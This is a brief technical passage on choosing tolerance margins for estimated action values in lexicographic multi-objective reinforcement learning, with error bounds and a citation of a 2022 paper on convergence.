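Learning algorithms need some tolerance because their estimates are never exact. If every estimated action value is within e of the truth, a margin of 2e keeps all the tied actions, and any action it keeps has a true loss of at most 4e. The margin therefore keeps exactly the tied actions once 4e is smaller than the smallest nonzero loss. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives learning algorithms that use a tolerance and proves that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies under suitable conditions. With finite data, however, the smallest nonzero loss is unknown, so a learner cannot tell whether two actions tie or one is slightly worse.
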